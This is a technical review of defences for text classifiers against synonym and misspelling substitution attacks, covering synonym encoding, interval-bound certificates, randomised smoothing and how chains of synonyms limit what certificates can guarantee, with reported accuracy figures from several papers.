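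Longer reviews contain other clues, but many of these would disappear too. In the altered reviews that Jia and colleagues printed, the attack changed "worst" to "toughest", "funny" to "hilarious" and "lackluster" to "puny". All three original words have neighbours, so each is in the largest class or a smaller one. Words with no neighbours would keep their own codes, but they are probably less useful for judging sentiment, because most words of praise or blame have near-synonyms.

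The number of remaining codes understates the loss. The smaller classes have at least two words each, so there are at most 3,244 of them. Adding the largest class and the words without neighbours gives at most 27,634 codes, or 55% of the original number. A classifier could use all of these codes and still be unable to tell "good" from "bad", because the two words share a code.

Jia and colleagues concluded that merging would lose "a significant amount of information", but they did not train a classifier on the merged vocabulary, so its accuracy is unknown. Instead, they kept a separate vector for each word and trained a classifier to give the same answer for all allowed versions of a review. This lowered accuracy on unaltered film reviews from 89% to 81% for one type of network.

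### A greedy way to assign codes

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, proposed a defence that merges synonyms without merging whole components. Three of them had also created the Improved Genetic Algorithm. Their Synonym Encoding Method replaces each word with a code before the text reaches the classifier. A word's synonyms are the ten nearest words within a distance of 0.5, again in a counter-fitted space. The program goes through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the least frequent. If a word already has a code, the program skips it. Otherwise it does the following:

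1. If any of the word's synonyms has a code, copy the code of the closest one.
2. If none has, use the word itself as a new code.
3. Give the same code to all of the word's synonyms that do not have one yet.

Suppose that in the chain good, decent, passable, mediocre, poor, each word is within 0.5 of the next but no other pair is that close. Suppose also that the order of frequency is good, poor, decent, mediocre, passable. The program gives "good" a new code and assigns the same code to "decent". "Poor" has no coded synonym, so it gets a second new code, which the program also assigns to "mediocre". The program skips "decent" and "mediocre" because they already have codes. "Passable" has two coded synonyms and gets the code of the closer one. If that is "decent", the code for "passable" is "good".

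Now suppose that "passable" is the second most frequent word. It gets the code "good" from "decent", and "mediocre" then gets the same code from "passable". The only synonym of "poor" is "mediocre", so when the program reaches "poor", it gives that word the code "good" too.

| Word | Code if "poor" comes before "passable" | Code if "passable" comes before "poor" |
|---|---|---|
| good | good | good |
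| decent | good | good |
| passable | good | good |
| mediocre | poor | good |
| poor | poor | good |

In the second case, a code has passed along four links, and the program never compared "poor" with "good". The limit of 0.5 applies to each step, as it did in the original genetic attack, so nothing limits the total distance. Wang and colleagues illustrated the same effect with a diagram in which a group of synonyms gets two codes when the words are taken in one order and only one code when they are taken in another.

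In the first case, the opposites have different codes, but so do the neighbours "passable" and "mediocre". If an attacker changes "a passable film" to "a mediocre film", the classifier's input changes from "a good film" to "a poor film". The encoding removes most of the small changes along the chain, but it turns the remaining one into a change between opposites.

If "good" and "bad" have different codes, every chain between them must contain at least one pair of neighbours with different codes, and that link is left exposed. If the vectors and distance limit are the same, the limit of ten synonyms would connect at least as many words as the limit of eight used by Jia and colleagues. "Good" and "bad" would therefore still be in one component, and the method could separate them only by giving some neighbours different codes.

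Processing words from most to least frequent probably helps keep common opposites apart. A word starts a new code only if none of its synonyms has one. If synonym links run both ways, two words that start codes must therefore be at least three links apart. If "good" and "bad" are that far apart and both are more common than the words between them, each can start its own code before the rarer words connect them.

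Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the order by sorting only the most frequent words and shuffling the rest. A completely random order hardly changed accuracy on unaltered text. Accuracy under attack was much lower, though still better than with no defence. Sorting the 5,000 most frequent words restored most of the protection for the smaller networks, and sorting 400 did the same for BERT. This may be because a random order more often separates a common word from its synonyms, which gives an attacker more useful replacements.

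### Accuracy under attack

The next table gives Wang and colleagues' results for film reviews under the genetic attack. They did not test Jia and colleagues' interval-bound defence on BERT because it does not scale to such large models.

| Classifier | Text | No defence | Synonym encoding | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | unaltered | 88.7% | 86.8% | 78.6% |
| | attacked | 7.1% | 71.8% | 71.5% |
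| LSTM, which reads word by word | unaltered | 87.3% | 86.8% | 79.5% |
| | attacked | 2.6% | 77.0% | 69.0% |
| BERT | unaltered | 92.3% | 89.5% | – |
| | attacked | 40.7% | 89.3% | – |

Synonym encoding lowers accuracy on unaltered reviews by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Wang and colleagues do not report whether "good" and "bad" received the same code, but merging the main words of praise and blame would probably have lowered accuracy by more than that.

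The drop under attack shows that the encoding gives some synonyms different codes. If all the replacements in a review had the same codes as the original words, the classifier would receive the same input and give the same answer. Each successful attack must therefore include at least one replacement that changes a code. Such replacements had little effect on BERT but reduced the accuracy of the convolutional network by 15 points. Each test used only 200 texts, so differences of a few points between the two defences may be due to chance.

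Synonym encoding did less well when Bouri and colleagues tested it again in 2026. They attacked 1,000 film reviews that the convolutional network had labelled correctly. The genetic attack left 63.5% of the answers correct, compared with 76.0% for interval bounds. Two other attacks, one using synonyms from WordNet and the other from HowNet, another database of word meanings, left 62.2% and 61.5% correct. These two can use words missing from the encoding's synonym lists. The genetic attack was almost as successful even though it takes its words from counter-fitted vectors, as the encoding does, so unfamiliar synonyms are unlikely to be the main weakness.

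*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) calls synonym encoding effective but objects that it "impedes the expressiveness of the network". Wang and colleagues had tried to address this kind of concern by replacing 10% of the words in news articles with arbitrary words, which lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by only 2.4 points. But that network sorted articles into four subjects, such as sports and business. An article about football contains many words that reveal its subject, while the verdict in a review may depend on one or two adjectives. The test therefore provides little evidence about the effect of merging words such as "good" and "mediocre".

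Wang and colleagues also varied the distance limit from 0 to 1.2. Accuracy under attack was highest at 0.5 and fell at higher limits, which they attributed to semantic drift. Raising the limit protects more synonyms but also merges words that are not synonyms.

### Merging words that share a misspelling

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, measured how much merging whole components hurts performance when the attacker uses misspellings instead of synonyms. The attacker could change each word once, by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or by swapping two adjacent letters, but had to keep the first and last letters. Two words are linked if they share a possible misspelling. "At" and "abet" can both become "aet", and "abet" and "about" can both become "abot". "At" and "about" share no misspelling, but they are in the same component because both are linked to "abet".

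Jones and colleagues grouped the 100,000 most frequent words in a large collection of American English either into the connected components or into smaller clusters. They built the smaller clusters by starting with every word on its own and repeatedly merging the pair of clusters that most improved a combined score. One part of the score, stability, rewards clusters for which a word's misspellings lead to few different codes. The other part, fidelity, penalises merging words that a classifier may need to tell apart. The components score best on stability alone, while keeping every word separate scores best on fidelity alone.

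The fidelity penalty depends on how often the words occur. For two words with frequencies p and q, the formula simplifies to

penalty = 2pq / (p + q)

If both words have frequency p, the penalty is p. If the second word is a hundred times rarer, the penalty is only about 0.02p, because a classifier learns to treat a shared code mainly like its most common word. For example, merging "at" with "abet" does little harm to sentences with "at", and few sentences contain "abet".

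Jones and colleagues gave the coded text to BERT and averaged the results over six tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews and recognising questions with the same meaning.

| | BERT alone | Components | Smaller clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered text | 86.2% | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Accuracy against all allowed misspellings | at most 6.6% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Inputs whose misspelled versions all have the same code | – | 61.9% | 45.9% |

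The last row is below 100% even for components, because texts contain words outside the vocabulary. The smaller clusters give this complete protection to fewer inputs, but they are more accurate on unaltered text and against misspellings. The clusters therefore resisted attacks better than protecting every linked pair did, even though they left some rare words exposed. The classifier gained more from distinguishing common words than it lost from the extra successful attacks.

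Merging the words in each component lowered BERT's score on unaltered text by 13.5 points, but the classifier remained useful. One reason is that the misspellings never change a word's first or last letter, so all the words in a component share their first and last letters, which keeps "good" and "bad" apart. Misspellings also link words regardless of meaning, so they merge opposites only by accident. Synonym links, however, join words that are relevant to the same judgement, and chains of them can merge common words with opposite meanings.

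Jones and colleagues wrote that their framework extends easily to synonyms, but they tested it only on misspellings. The count by Jia and colleagues suggests that the component version would work badly for sentiment. The version with smaller clusters might do better, but its fidelity penalty does not depend on meaning, so the penalty would be the same for merging "good" with "great" as for merging "good" with "bad" if "great" and "bad" were equally common.

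In a second experiment, the attacker could misspell a word by putting its inner letters in any order, as in "peabreuottin" for "perturbation". Any series of reorderings is equivalent to a single one, so a word's direct neighbours already make up its whole component. With merging, average accuracy was 81.4% both on unaltered text and against every possible reordering. BERT alone averaged 86.2% on unaltered text and at most 15.7% against reorderings. Merging therefore loses much less accuracy when the links are transitive. Synonym links are not transitive, so protecting all direct neighbours also merges words that nobody had listed as synonyms.

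### When a classifier ignores too much

Even without merged codes, a classifier can become too insensitive to changes of meaning. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) distinguished "fickle" errors, where the answer changes although the meaning has not, from "obstinate" errors, where the answer stays the same although it should change. In one example of an obstinate error, BERT first correctly labelled two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates. When "sameness" replaced "difference" in one of them, BERT still labelled them duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

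Chen and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They compared ordinary training with training that replaces words with random synonyms. They then attacked the models by swapping in synonyms to try to change the answer, and separately by replacing one word with its WordNet antonym to see whether the answer wrongly stayed the same.

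| Model | Training | Successful synonym attacks | Successful antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ordinary | 36% | 56% |
| BERT | with random synonyms | 11% | 63% |
| RoBERTa | ordinary | 31% | 56% |
| RoBERTa | with random synonyms | 10% | 67% |

Training with synonyms prevented most synonym attacks but made the models miss more antonyms. The miss rates for antonyms are probably too high because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledged, an antonym does not always change the correct answer. The increase is more informative, since the models faced the same type of attack under both kinds of training. Part of the increase may come from the synonym lists, which Chen and colleagues took from GloVe vectors. If the vectors were not counter-fitted, the lists may have contained some antonyms, and the models would then have learned to ignore them.

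Training could also avoid the trade-off in these models. Another form of training against synonym attacks reduced their success rate on BERT to 22% and left the rate for antonym attacks at about 57%. Chen and colleagues' method trains a model to represent a sentence similarly after a synonym swap and differently after an antonym swap. One version reduced the success rate on BERT to 26% for synonym attacks and 34% for antonym attacks. If "good" and "bad" shared a code, no such training could separate them, because the model would receive the same input for both words.

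## What certificates can promise along a chain of sentences

Merging linked words gives "good" and "bad" the same code in every sentence. A certificate only requires the classifier to give the same answer for one sentence and its allowed variants, so the classifier can still treat "good" and "bad" differently in other sentences. Synonym chains limit which sentences can have certificates, but this limit is barely visible in the usual test results.

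### Substitutions measured from the original sentence

Jia and colleagues drew up the substitution sets from the original text before any word changed, and filtered them with a language model. Their test compares two versions of a passage that runs from six words before the position to six words after it:

log P(passage with the replacement) ≥ log P(passage with the original word) − 5

If the logarithms are natural, a replacement can make the passage up to e⁵ (about 148) times less probable. The test is therefore lenient and mainly removes nonsense. Because the sets never change, a two-hop neighbour is allowed only if it is also a one-hop neighbour.

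During training, Jia and colleagues skipped the language-model test and used all the neighbours, so the classifier had to withstand more substitutions than the evaluation allowed. They also deleted every word missing from the counter-fitted vocabulary. The attacker cannot replace such words, so a classifier could otherwise have been certified by relying on them.

### A certificate for two words

Interval bound propagation calculates a lowest and a highest possible value for every number inside the classifier. Suppose the text is "good film", the substitution sets are {good, great, fine} and {film, movie}, and each word vector has two numbers. The classifier adds the two vectors, then computes a score by doubling the first number of the sum and subtracting the second. A score above zero means "positive".

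| Word | Vector | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| good | (2, 1) | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| great | (3, 3) | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| fine | (1, 0) | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| film | (0, 1) | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| movie | (1, 2) | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The lowest score among the six possible texts is 1, for "fine film", so no substitution changes the answer. The interval calculation doesn't try the texts one by one:

1. For the first word, the first number lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 3.
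2. For the second word, the ranges are 0 to 1 and 1 to 2.
3. The totals therefore lie between 1 and 4 and between 1 and 5.
4. The lowest possible score is 2 × 1 − 5 = −3.

The bound of −3 is below zero, so it gives no certificate, even though every substitution is harmless. It is too loose because it combines the first number of "fine" with the second number of "great", as if one word had both.

Now suppose the classifier first converts each vector into its contribution, and the program then calculates the intervals. The first word contributes between 2 and 3 and the second between −1 and 0, so the score lies between 1 and 3. This proves that all six texts are labelled positive.

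Jia and colleagues used a less extreme version of this idea, a trainable layer that transforms each word vector before the program calculates any intervals. When they left out the layer, or calculated the intervals before it, their convolutional network reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on their development reviews. Once the program has intervals for the transformed vectors, it works through the rest of the network layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the lowest value combines the low ends of inputs with positive weights and the high ends of inputs with negative weights. For a function that never decreases, the program applies it to both ends of the interval.

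The proof holds for every point inside the starting intervals, including points that match no word. In the example, an unlisted word that contributed 2.5 would be covered by accident. Users can still rely on the certificate only for the listed words, because other words may fall outside the intervals.

### Results on film reviews

Jia and colleagues trained their networks to reduce both the ordinary error and the worst error that the intervals allowed. They widened the intervals gradually, starting from single points. Starting at full width instead lowered the convolutional network's certified accuracy by about five percentage points.

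The next table gives their results for convolutional networks on IMDB film reviews. The last two columns come from 1,000 test reviews.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With four random variants of each review | – | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |

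The attack can miss a harmful substitution, and the bound can be too loose, so the true share of reviews that withstand every substitution lies between the last two figures. These figures differ by eight reviews in 1,000 for the network trained with interval bounds. For the network trained on random variants, the true share could be between 0.3% and 35.2%.

The LSTM trained with interval bounds had a certified accuracy of only 63.0%. Jia and colleagues suspected that looseness builds up as such a network reads word by word. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) proved that this can happen by constructing a small LSTM in which the effect of a changed input fades, but the calculated interval settles at a width of at least 0.94, however small the change. They also showed that in Mamba, a newer type of network that also reads in order, any looseness comes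 from the calculations at each word, not from passing information from one word to the next.

Other recent figures are hard to compare with the 74.2%. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* introduced the Growth Bound Matrix, which sets an upper limit on how fast each output can change with each input number. Multiplying these limits by the size of a substitution limits its effect, and a review could be certified if that effect were always smaller than the classifier's lead for the correct label. But the 84.3% that the paper calls "certified robust accuracy" matches the accuracy in its results table under an attack with HowNet synonyms, so it reflects how often one attack failed rather than how often a proof succeeded.

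Bouri and colleagues added limits on curvature, which is how fast those rates of change can vary. Their formula adds a curvature term to the earlier limit. The extra term may help in training, but it cannot tighten the guarantee, since the matrix already covers the steepest slope anywhere in the permitted range and the earlier limit therefore holds without it. Under the genetic attack, their convolutional network kept its answer on 83.0% of the reviews it had first labelled correctly. It had labelled 79.4% of unaltered reviews correctly, so it stayed correct on about 66% of all reviews.

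### What a chain rules out

Let s₀, …, sₙ be a series of sentences in which each one is an allowed variant of the one before. If a sentence in the series has a certificate, the classifier gives the next sentence the same label. So if every sentence before the last has a certificate, the first and last sentences must have the same label.

Suppose that s₀ praises a film and sₙ condemns it, and that the classifier labels both correctly. The label must change somewhere along the chain, and the sentence just before the change cannot have a certificate. That sentence could be s₀ itself. If s₀ and sₙ both have certificates, at least one sentence between them has none.

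The invented chain from "good" to "poor" shows where the gap falls. Suppose each word's only neighbours are the words next to it in the chain, nothing else in the sentence can change, and the classifier switches labels between "passable" and "mediocre".

| Sentence | Label | Certificate possible? |
|---|---|---|
| a good film | positive | yes |
| a decent film | positive | yes |
| a passable film | positive | no |
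| a mediocre film | negative | no |
| a poor film | negative | yes |

The certificate for "a good film" covers "a decent film", and the one for "a decent film" covers "a passable film". No certificate covers both "a good film" and "a poor film". Certificates for overlapping sets combine into one for a longer chain only if every sentence in that chain has a certificate.

"Good" and "poor" differ in meaning, so an accurate classifier has to change its prediction somewhere between them, and a lukewarm verdict is a sensible place to do so. The missing certificates are therefore not a defect in this case. Jia and colleagues found a similar pattern. When the genetic attack fooled the network trained with interval bounds, that network had been more than 70% confident in its original prediction in only 14% of cases, compared with 92% for the ordinary network.

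A classifier with a certificate for every possible sentence would have to give the same label to all sentences connected by substitutions. In effect, it would treat all words in a connected component as the same word, as merged codes do.

### One-way links, filters and odd sentences

The first condition to check is whether the links run in both directions. "Passable" may have "mediocre" among its eight nearest neighbours while "mediocre" has eight neighbours closer than "passable". In that case, only "a passable film" would have to lack a certificate, and "a mediocre film" could still have one.

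Even if the links in a chain point in different directions, its sentences cannot all have certificates when the two ends have different labels. If either of two adjacent sentences has the other in its allowed set, a certificate for that sentence guarantees that both get the same label. So if every sentence has a certificate, including the last, the whole chain gets the same label. This matters for the class of 19,122 words that Jia and colleagues found, because they ignored direction when merging. If all listed neighbours are allowed, a classifier that gives "a good film" and "a bad film" different labels must lack a certificate for at least one sentence in any chain between them.

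The language-model test can remove links between words, but only in some cases. Suppose two words are neighbours of each other, and replacing the first with the second lowers the log-probability of the passage by 8. The test blocks this swap because it allows a drop of at most 5, but it allows the reverse swap, which raises the log-probability by 8. When only one word changes at a time, the test can make a two-way link one-way but cannot remove it. It removes a link completely only if the link was already one-way and the test blocks that direction. Even then, another chain may connect the two words. A filter that rejected every sentence below a fixed probability would break chains more often.

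Some sentences along a chain may be odd. For example, the WordNet chain from "good" to "bad" leads through "heavy teeth". The argument still holds, because a classifier assigns a label to any text and the sentences in the middle need no correct label. But a missing certificate matters little in practice if nobody would write the sentence, and the argument doesn't show whether the sentence without a certificate is odd or ordinary.

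### Why certified accuracy can still be high

A single label change along a chain rules out certificates for at most two of its sentences, however long the chain is. A chain with 20 links has 21 sentences, so 19 of them, or about 90%, could still have certificates.

Certified accuracy also covers only the sentences in a test set. A typical review has so many allowed variants that a test set of 1,000 reviews is very unlikely to contain two neighbouring members of a chain. The uncertified sentences can all be outside the test set.

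Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, proved a related result for numerical inputs, such as images. If a classifier gives a constant answer within a distance ε of each of two points, and the two answers differ, the points must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, some point would lie within ε of both and would have to receive two labels. Similarly, two certified texts with different labels cannot share an allowed variant. Substitution does not change the number of words, so reviews of different lengths never share a variant, and reviews of the same length share one only if their substitution sets overlap at every position. Chains therefore barely limit certified accuracy, and even 100% on a test set would not show that the classifier was robust on all texts.

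Leino and colleagues suggested letting the classifier decline to answer near a boundary, so that it never gives different labels to two points within the chosen distance of each other. In the example, it could answer "no verdict" for "a passable film" and "a mediocre film", which shows the user where the gap is but doesn't remove it.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that the robustness of non-trivial classifiers cannot be certified, because there must be a point between any two classes where robustness fails. This argument rules out robustness at every input, but a proof of robustness at one input can still be valid. In text, whether robustness must fail somewhere also depends on which sentences synonym substitutions can connect. If no chain of substitutions connected praise to criticism, a classifier could have certificates for all sentences and still distinguish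 praise from criticism.

### Searching near the test sentences

In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) looked for robustness failures just outside a test set. Their method first replaces a few words of a test sentence with any words that are likely in that position according to a language model, which produces other natural sentences. It then swaps one word in a new sentence for a listed synonym and checks whether the classifier's label changes. If the label changes, the sentence from before the synonym swap is a "vulnerable example".

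In one example, a reviewer compares a film to a bad high school production of *Grease*. The first stage changed "grease" to "musicals". A simple classifier trained with interval bounds then labeled the sentence negative with "bad" but positive when "unhealthy" replaced it.

The test compares the labels of two new sentences that differ by one synonym. It does not compare either label with the original label, so the sentences from the first stage do not have to keep the original meaning. If the first stage turned praise into criticism, the synonym swap should still leave the criticism negative. The first stage is therefore not a synonym chain, even though it may change several words in a row.

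Zhang and colleagues used 872 short film-review sentences, but only 100 for the slower genetic attack. They tested three types of classifier trained by Jia and colleagues' method, and a small transformer trained to withstand up to six substitutions. The last two columns show how often they found a vulnerable example after changing at most two or at most six words in the first stage.

| Classifier with robust training | Genetic attack on the test sentence | Vulnerable example, up to two changes | Vulnerable example, up to six changes |
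|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 28.0% | 81.5% | 88.4% |
| Convolutional network | 23.0% | 91.0% | 96.0% |
| LSTM | 24.0% | 62.9% | 77.5% |
| Transformer | 56.0% | 91.2% | 96.2% |

On the convolutional network, robust training lowered the genetic attack's success rate from 62.0% to 23.0%, but the success rate of the search for vulnerable examples within six word changes fell only from 99.8% to 96.0%. Successful searches changed an average of 1.3 words in the first stage. These results don't contradict any certificate, because the certificates covered the test sentences, not the new sentences produced by the search. A vulnerable example cannot have a certificate that covers the synonym swap, so almost every test sentence is close to one that cannot be certified against such a swap.

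These rates do not show how common the gaps are. With 20 candidates for each position, a 20-word sentence has up to 190 × 20 × 20 = 76,000 versions with exactly two changes, and the search succeeds if it finds a single failure among them. A random sample of the new sentences would give a better estimate of how often an ordinary text lacks robustness.

Some of the label changes may also be correct. Zhang and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of 100 vulnerable examples before and after the synonym swap, and the judgement stayed the same for 71%, compared with 85% for the original test sentences. If 71% also held for the convolutional network, about two thirds of the test sentences would still have a nearby failure that people would recognise as a mistake.

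### Substitution sets in 2025 and 2026

The Growth Bound Matrix paper and its 2026 extension both use fixed substitution sets of up to eight neighbours within a distance of 0.5, which both describe as a distance "in the GloVe embedding space". That wording may be loose, because both papers also say they follow Jia and colleagues, who used counter-fitted vectors to choose the substitutions and GloVe vectors only as input to the classifier. If the distances were measured between unadjusted GloVe vectors, that would be a poor choice, because those vectors place "east" next to "west", so an opposite could be only one step away.

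Xie and Alanwar use up to eight counter-fitted neighbours within a distance of 0.5. They draw the smallest box around the vectors of these words and can shrink it towards the original word by a factor between 0 and 1. The full-size box covers every combination of substitutions, but a smaller box leaves out at least some of the synonyms, so a certificate for it doesn't cover the whole substitution set.

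In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) first compute the largest distance by which all the word vectors in a sentence can move without changing the model's answer. They then check whether the farthest listed synonym lies within that distance. Unlisted words can lie within it too, so the program may verify more substitutions than the list contains.

They also deliberately treat some opposites as interchangeable. For a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, they trained the word vectors so that "male" and "female" lie close together, because swapping them should not affect the answer. They obtained certificates for 90% of 50 sentences with one transformer and 12% with a deeper one, although both had 88% accuracy. Whether a substitution set may contain opposites depends on the task, since a chain from "good" to "bad" would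 ruin a sentiment classifier.

*CluCERT* certifies large language models against any change to a limited number of words. It uses synonyms only to create random variants of the text, and the certificate does not depend on a synonym list. A certificate for "a good film" that allowed one change would therefore also have to cover "a bad film". If two texts of the same length have different labels and each is certified for up to d changes, they must differ in more than 2d words.

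*CERT-ED* (2024) uses edit distance, which can also count insertions and deletions. A series of small edits connects any two texts, so any classifier that gives more than one answer must have some texts whose answers can't be certified against small edits. The paper suggests that sentiment classification is especially sensitive to whether single words such as "not" are present.

None of these definitions extends to neighbours of neighbours. The main experiments on the Growth Bound Matrix, its 2026 extension and the income classifier also test each input separately, without checking for chains. Certifying one input doesn't require such a check, but it would show where along a chain the certificates stop. It could also be quick. Jia and colleagues calculated certificates for 1,000 reviews in five seconds, so at that speed, checking 1,000 chains of ten reviews each would take less than a minute.

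## Defences that add noise from synonyms of synonyms

A defence that guarantees robustness only against direct synonyms can still use more distant words in its calculations. This happens in randomised smoothing, which classifies many random variants of a text and takes a vote. If an attacker replaces a word, the defence generates variants based on the new word instead. Many of these may be the same as before, so the vote may hardly change.

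The attacker chooses replacements for a word from a substitution set, and the defence draws its own random replacements from a noise set. A wide noise set may include words linked to the original only by a long chain of synonyms, even its antonym. Depending on the method, such words can make the guarantee false, change what it covers, or only reduce the classifier's accuracy.

### Certificates from overlapping noise sets

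*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) links two words as synonyms if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.8. The vectors are counter-fitted, with one further adjustment. A word's substitution set contains the word itself and every word linked to it, and the attacker may change every word in the text.

The program builds a word's noise set by finding every word connected to it by a chain of synonyms of any length. It keeps the K words most similar to the original, or all of them if there are fewer than K. K is usually 100. To make each variant, the program replaces every word with a member of its noise set, chosen uniformly at random. The set includes the original word, so a word with a set of 100 stays unchanged only 1% of the time.

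The certificate depends on how much the noise sets of neighbouring words overlap. Suppose that K is 4, and that these are the noise sets for "good" and its synonym "fine":

- good: {good, great, fine, decent}
- fine: {fine, good, decent, passable}

The sets share three of their four words. If an attacker changes "good film" to "fine film", the shared words are as likely as before, and "passable" replaces "great". Even if the classifier gives opposite answers for these two words, at most a quarter of the vote can move from one label to another.

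For each word x, the program finds the synonym x′ whose noise set overlaps least with its own:

q(x) = min |P(x) ∩ P(x′)| / |P(x)|

Here P(x) is the noise set of x, and the bars count its words. A text of L words has an overlap for each position, and the program multiplies them, because an attack leaves a variant equally likely only if every word in it comes from a shared part. The vote share of any label can then change by at most

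b = 1 − q(x₁) × q(x₂) × … × q(x_L)

In the worst case, the leading label loses b and the runner-up gains b, so the certificate requires the leading label to be ahead by more than 2b.

If ten words each have an overlap of 0.99 and the rest have an overlap of 1, the product is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. The bound b is then about 0.096, and the required margin is about 0.19. With two labels, a vote of 60% to 40% just meets this margin, but 59% to 41% does not.

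The program cannot classify every possible variant, so Ye and colleagues estimated the vote from 5,000 random ones. To keep the chance of a wrong certificate at or below 1%, they required an extra margin, which works out at about 0.046 for two labels. In the example, the measured lead would have to be about 0.24.

The proof holds whatever the noise words mean. It requires a word and its synonyms to have noise sets of equal size, which the construction ensures. Synonyms belong to the same connected component, so either both noise sets have K words or both contain the whole component. Drift in meaning therefore cannot make the certificate false. It also cannot extend the guarantee to more words, because the guarantee does not cover words that are only in the noise set.

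### Why small components cost nothing

Suppose that "film", "movie" and "picture" form a component of their own. With K set to 100, each has the same noise set, which contains all three words. Their overlap is 1, so they add nothing to b. "A good film" and "a good movie" have the same variants with the same probabilities, so their votes must be identical for any classifier. A word without synonyms also adds nothing to b, because its noise set contains only the word itself.

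Adding noise from synonyms of synonyms is a random version of merging linked words into one code, and it has the same drawback. If "good" and "bad" belonged to a component of at most K words, the smoothed classifier could not distinguish them.

In a larger component, noise sets can differ. Each set has 100 words, so sets that differ have an overlap of at most 0.99. Even if every variant gets the same label, a text can be certified only if it has at most 64 words with an overlap of 0.99, or six with an overlap of 0.9. IMDB film reviews average more than 200 words, so most words in a certified review of average length must have an overlap of exactly 1, most likely because they belong to small components or have no synonyms.

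Ye and colleagues did not report the size of their components, so it is unclear whether "good" and "bad" were in the same one. Their cosine limit of 0.8 is looser than the genetic attack's distance limit of 0.5, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.875. On the same vectors, their limit would connect at least as many words as Jia and colleagues did, but Ye and colleagues adjusted their vectors further, which changes the similarities.

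### How wide the noise should be

With K set to 100, the convolutional network had a certified accuracy of 81.16% on film reviews, compared with 79.74% for the interval-bound method of Jia and colleagues on the same synonym sets. The difference is about 18 of 1,250 reviews and could be due to chance. The gain was clearer on Amazon reviews, from 14.00% to 24.92%. The method needs only a classifier's predictions, so Ye and colleagues could also apply it to BERT, which reached 87.35% on film reviews.

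They then varied K for the convolutional network. "Clean accuracy" in the table is the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered reviews.

| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.89 points |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.16 points |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.93 points |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.85 points |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.41 points |

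Raising K to 100 greatly increases certified accuracy, the share of reviews that are both correctly classified and certified, and barely affects accuracy on unaltered reviews. Beyond K = 100, the gap between the two keeps shrinking, but certified accuracy falls because the classifier makes many more mistakes on unaltered reviews. Certified accuracy is about the same at K = 1,000 as at K = 20. At K = 20, the classifier is usually right but the proof often fails. By K = 1,000, the classifier is often wrong, though the proof nearly always works when the classifier is right.

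The fall in clean accuracy between K = 100 and K = 1,000 must come from words in components of more than 100 words, since the other noise sets do not change. Drift is a plausible cause, because nine out of ten replacements in a noise set of 1,000 words come from outside the nearest 100. Losing the original word cannot explain the fall, because the original already appears only 1% of the time at K = 100. The nearest 100 words must preserve most of the information the classifier uses, and the next 900 much less.

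This does not show that the extra words have opposite meanings, because unrelated words would also obscure a reviewer's opinion. Overlap between the noise sets also does damage. In a component of 1,500 words, any two noise sets of 1,000 words share at least 500, so the variants for "good" and "bad" would share at least half their words at that position, however well the program ranked the words. Training may also play a part, because the classifier learned from reviews with the same kind of noise and may have needed more than ten rounds.

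Two experiments could separate some of these causes. Removing listed antonyms from the noise sets while keeping the sets the same size would show how much of the loss comes from reversed meanings. Replacing the 900 more distant words with random ones would show whether a synonym chain still preserves useful meaning at that distance. Ye and colleagues tried neither, but they described their noise sets as "heuristic" and possibly not optimal.

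### Training on neighbours of neighbours

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) also goes beyond direct synonyms, but stops at two hops. Its noise consists of mixtures of word vectors, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The set of all such mixtures of some vectors is called their convex hull. The hull of two vectors is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is usually a triangle.

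The weights are random draws from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α determines how evenly they are spread. If α is close to zero, almost all the weight falls on one word, so the mixture resembles an ordinary substitution. A very large α brings the mixture close to the average of all the vectors.

During training, the program draws mixtures from the hull of a word, its one-hop neighbours and its two-hop neighbours. At test time, it draws 16 random mixtures from the hull of only the word and its one-hop neighbours, classifies each one and averages the predictions, giving more weight to confident ones.

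The chain "good, decent, passable, mediocre, poor" shows why the training hull has to be larger. Suppose that each word's only neighbours are the words next to it, and that an attacker changes "a good film" to "a decent film". The program then draws its noise from "decent" and its neighbours, so the mixture can include "passable", which is two hops from "good". A classifier trained only on mixtures of "good" and "decent" would not have learned to classify this mixture as positive. Because the substitution and the noise can each add one hop, two hops are exactly enough to cover every mixture that an allowed substitution can produce.

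The same example shows a drawback. "Passable" is also two hops from "poor", so the two-hop hulls of "good" and "poor" meet at "passable", although their one-hop hulls have no word in common. The classifier therefore learns from reviews that call a film good that mixtures with "passable" are positive, and learns the opposite from reviews that call a film poor.

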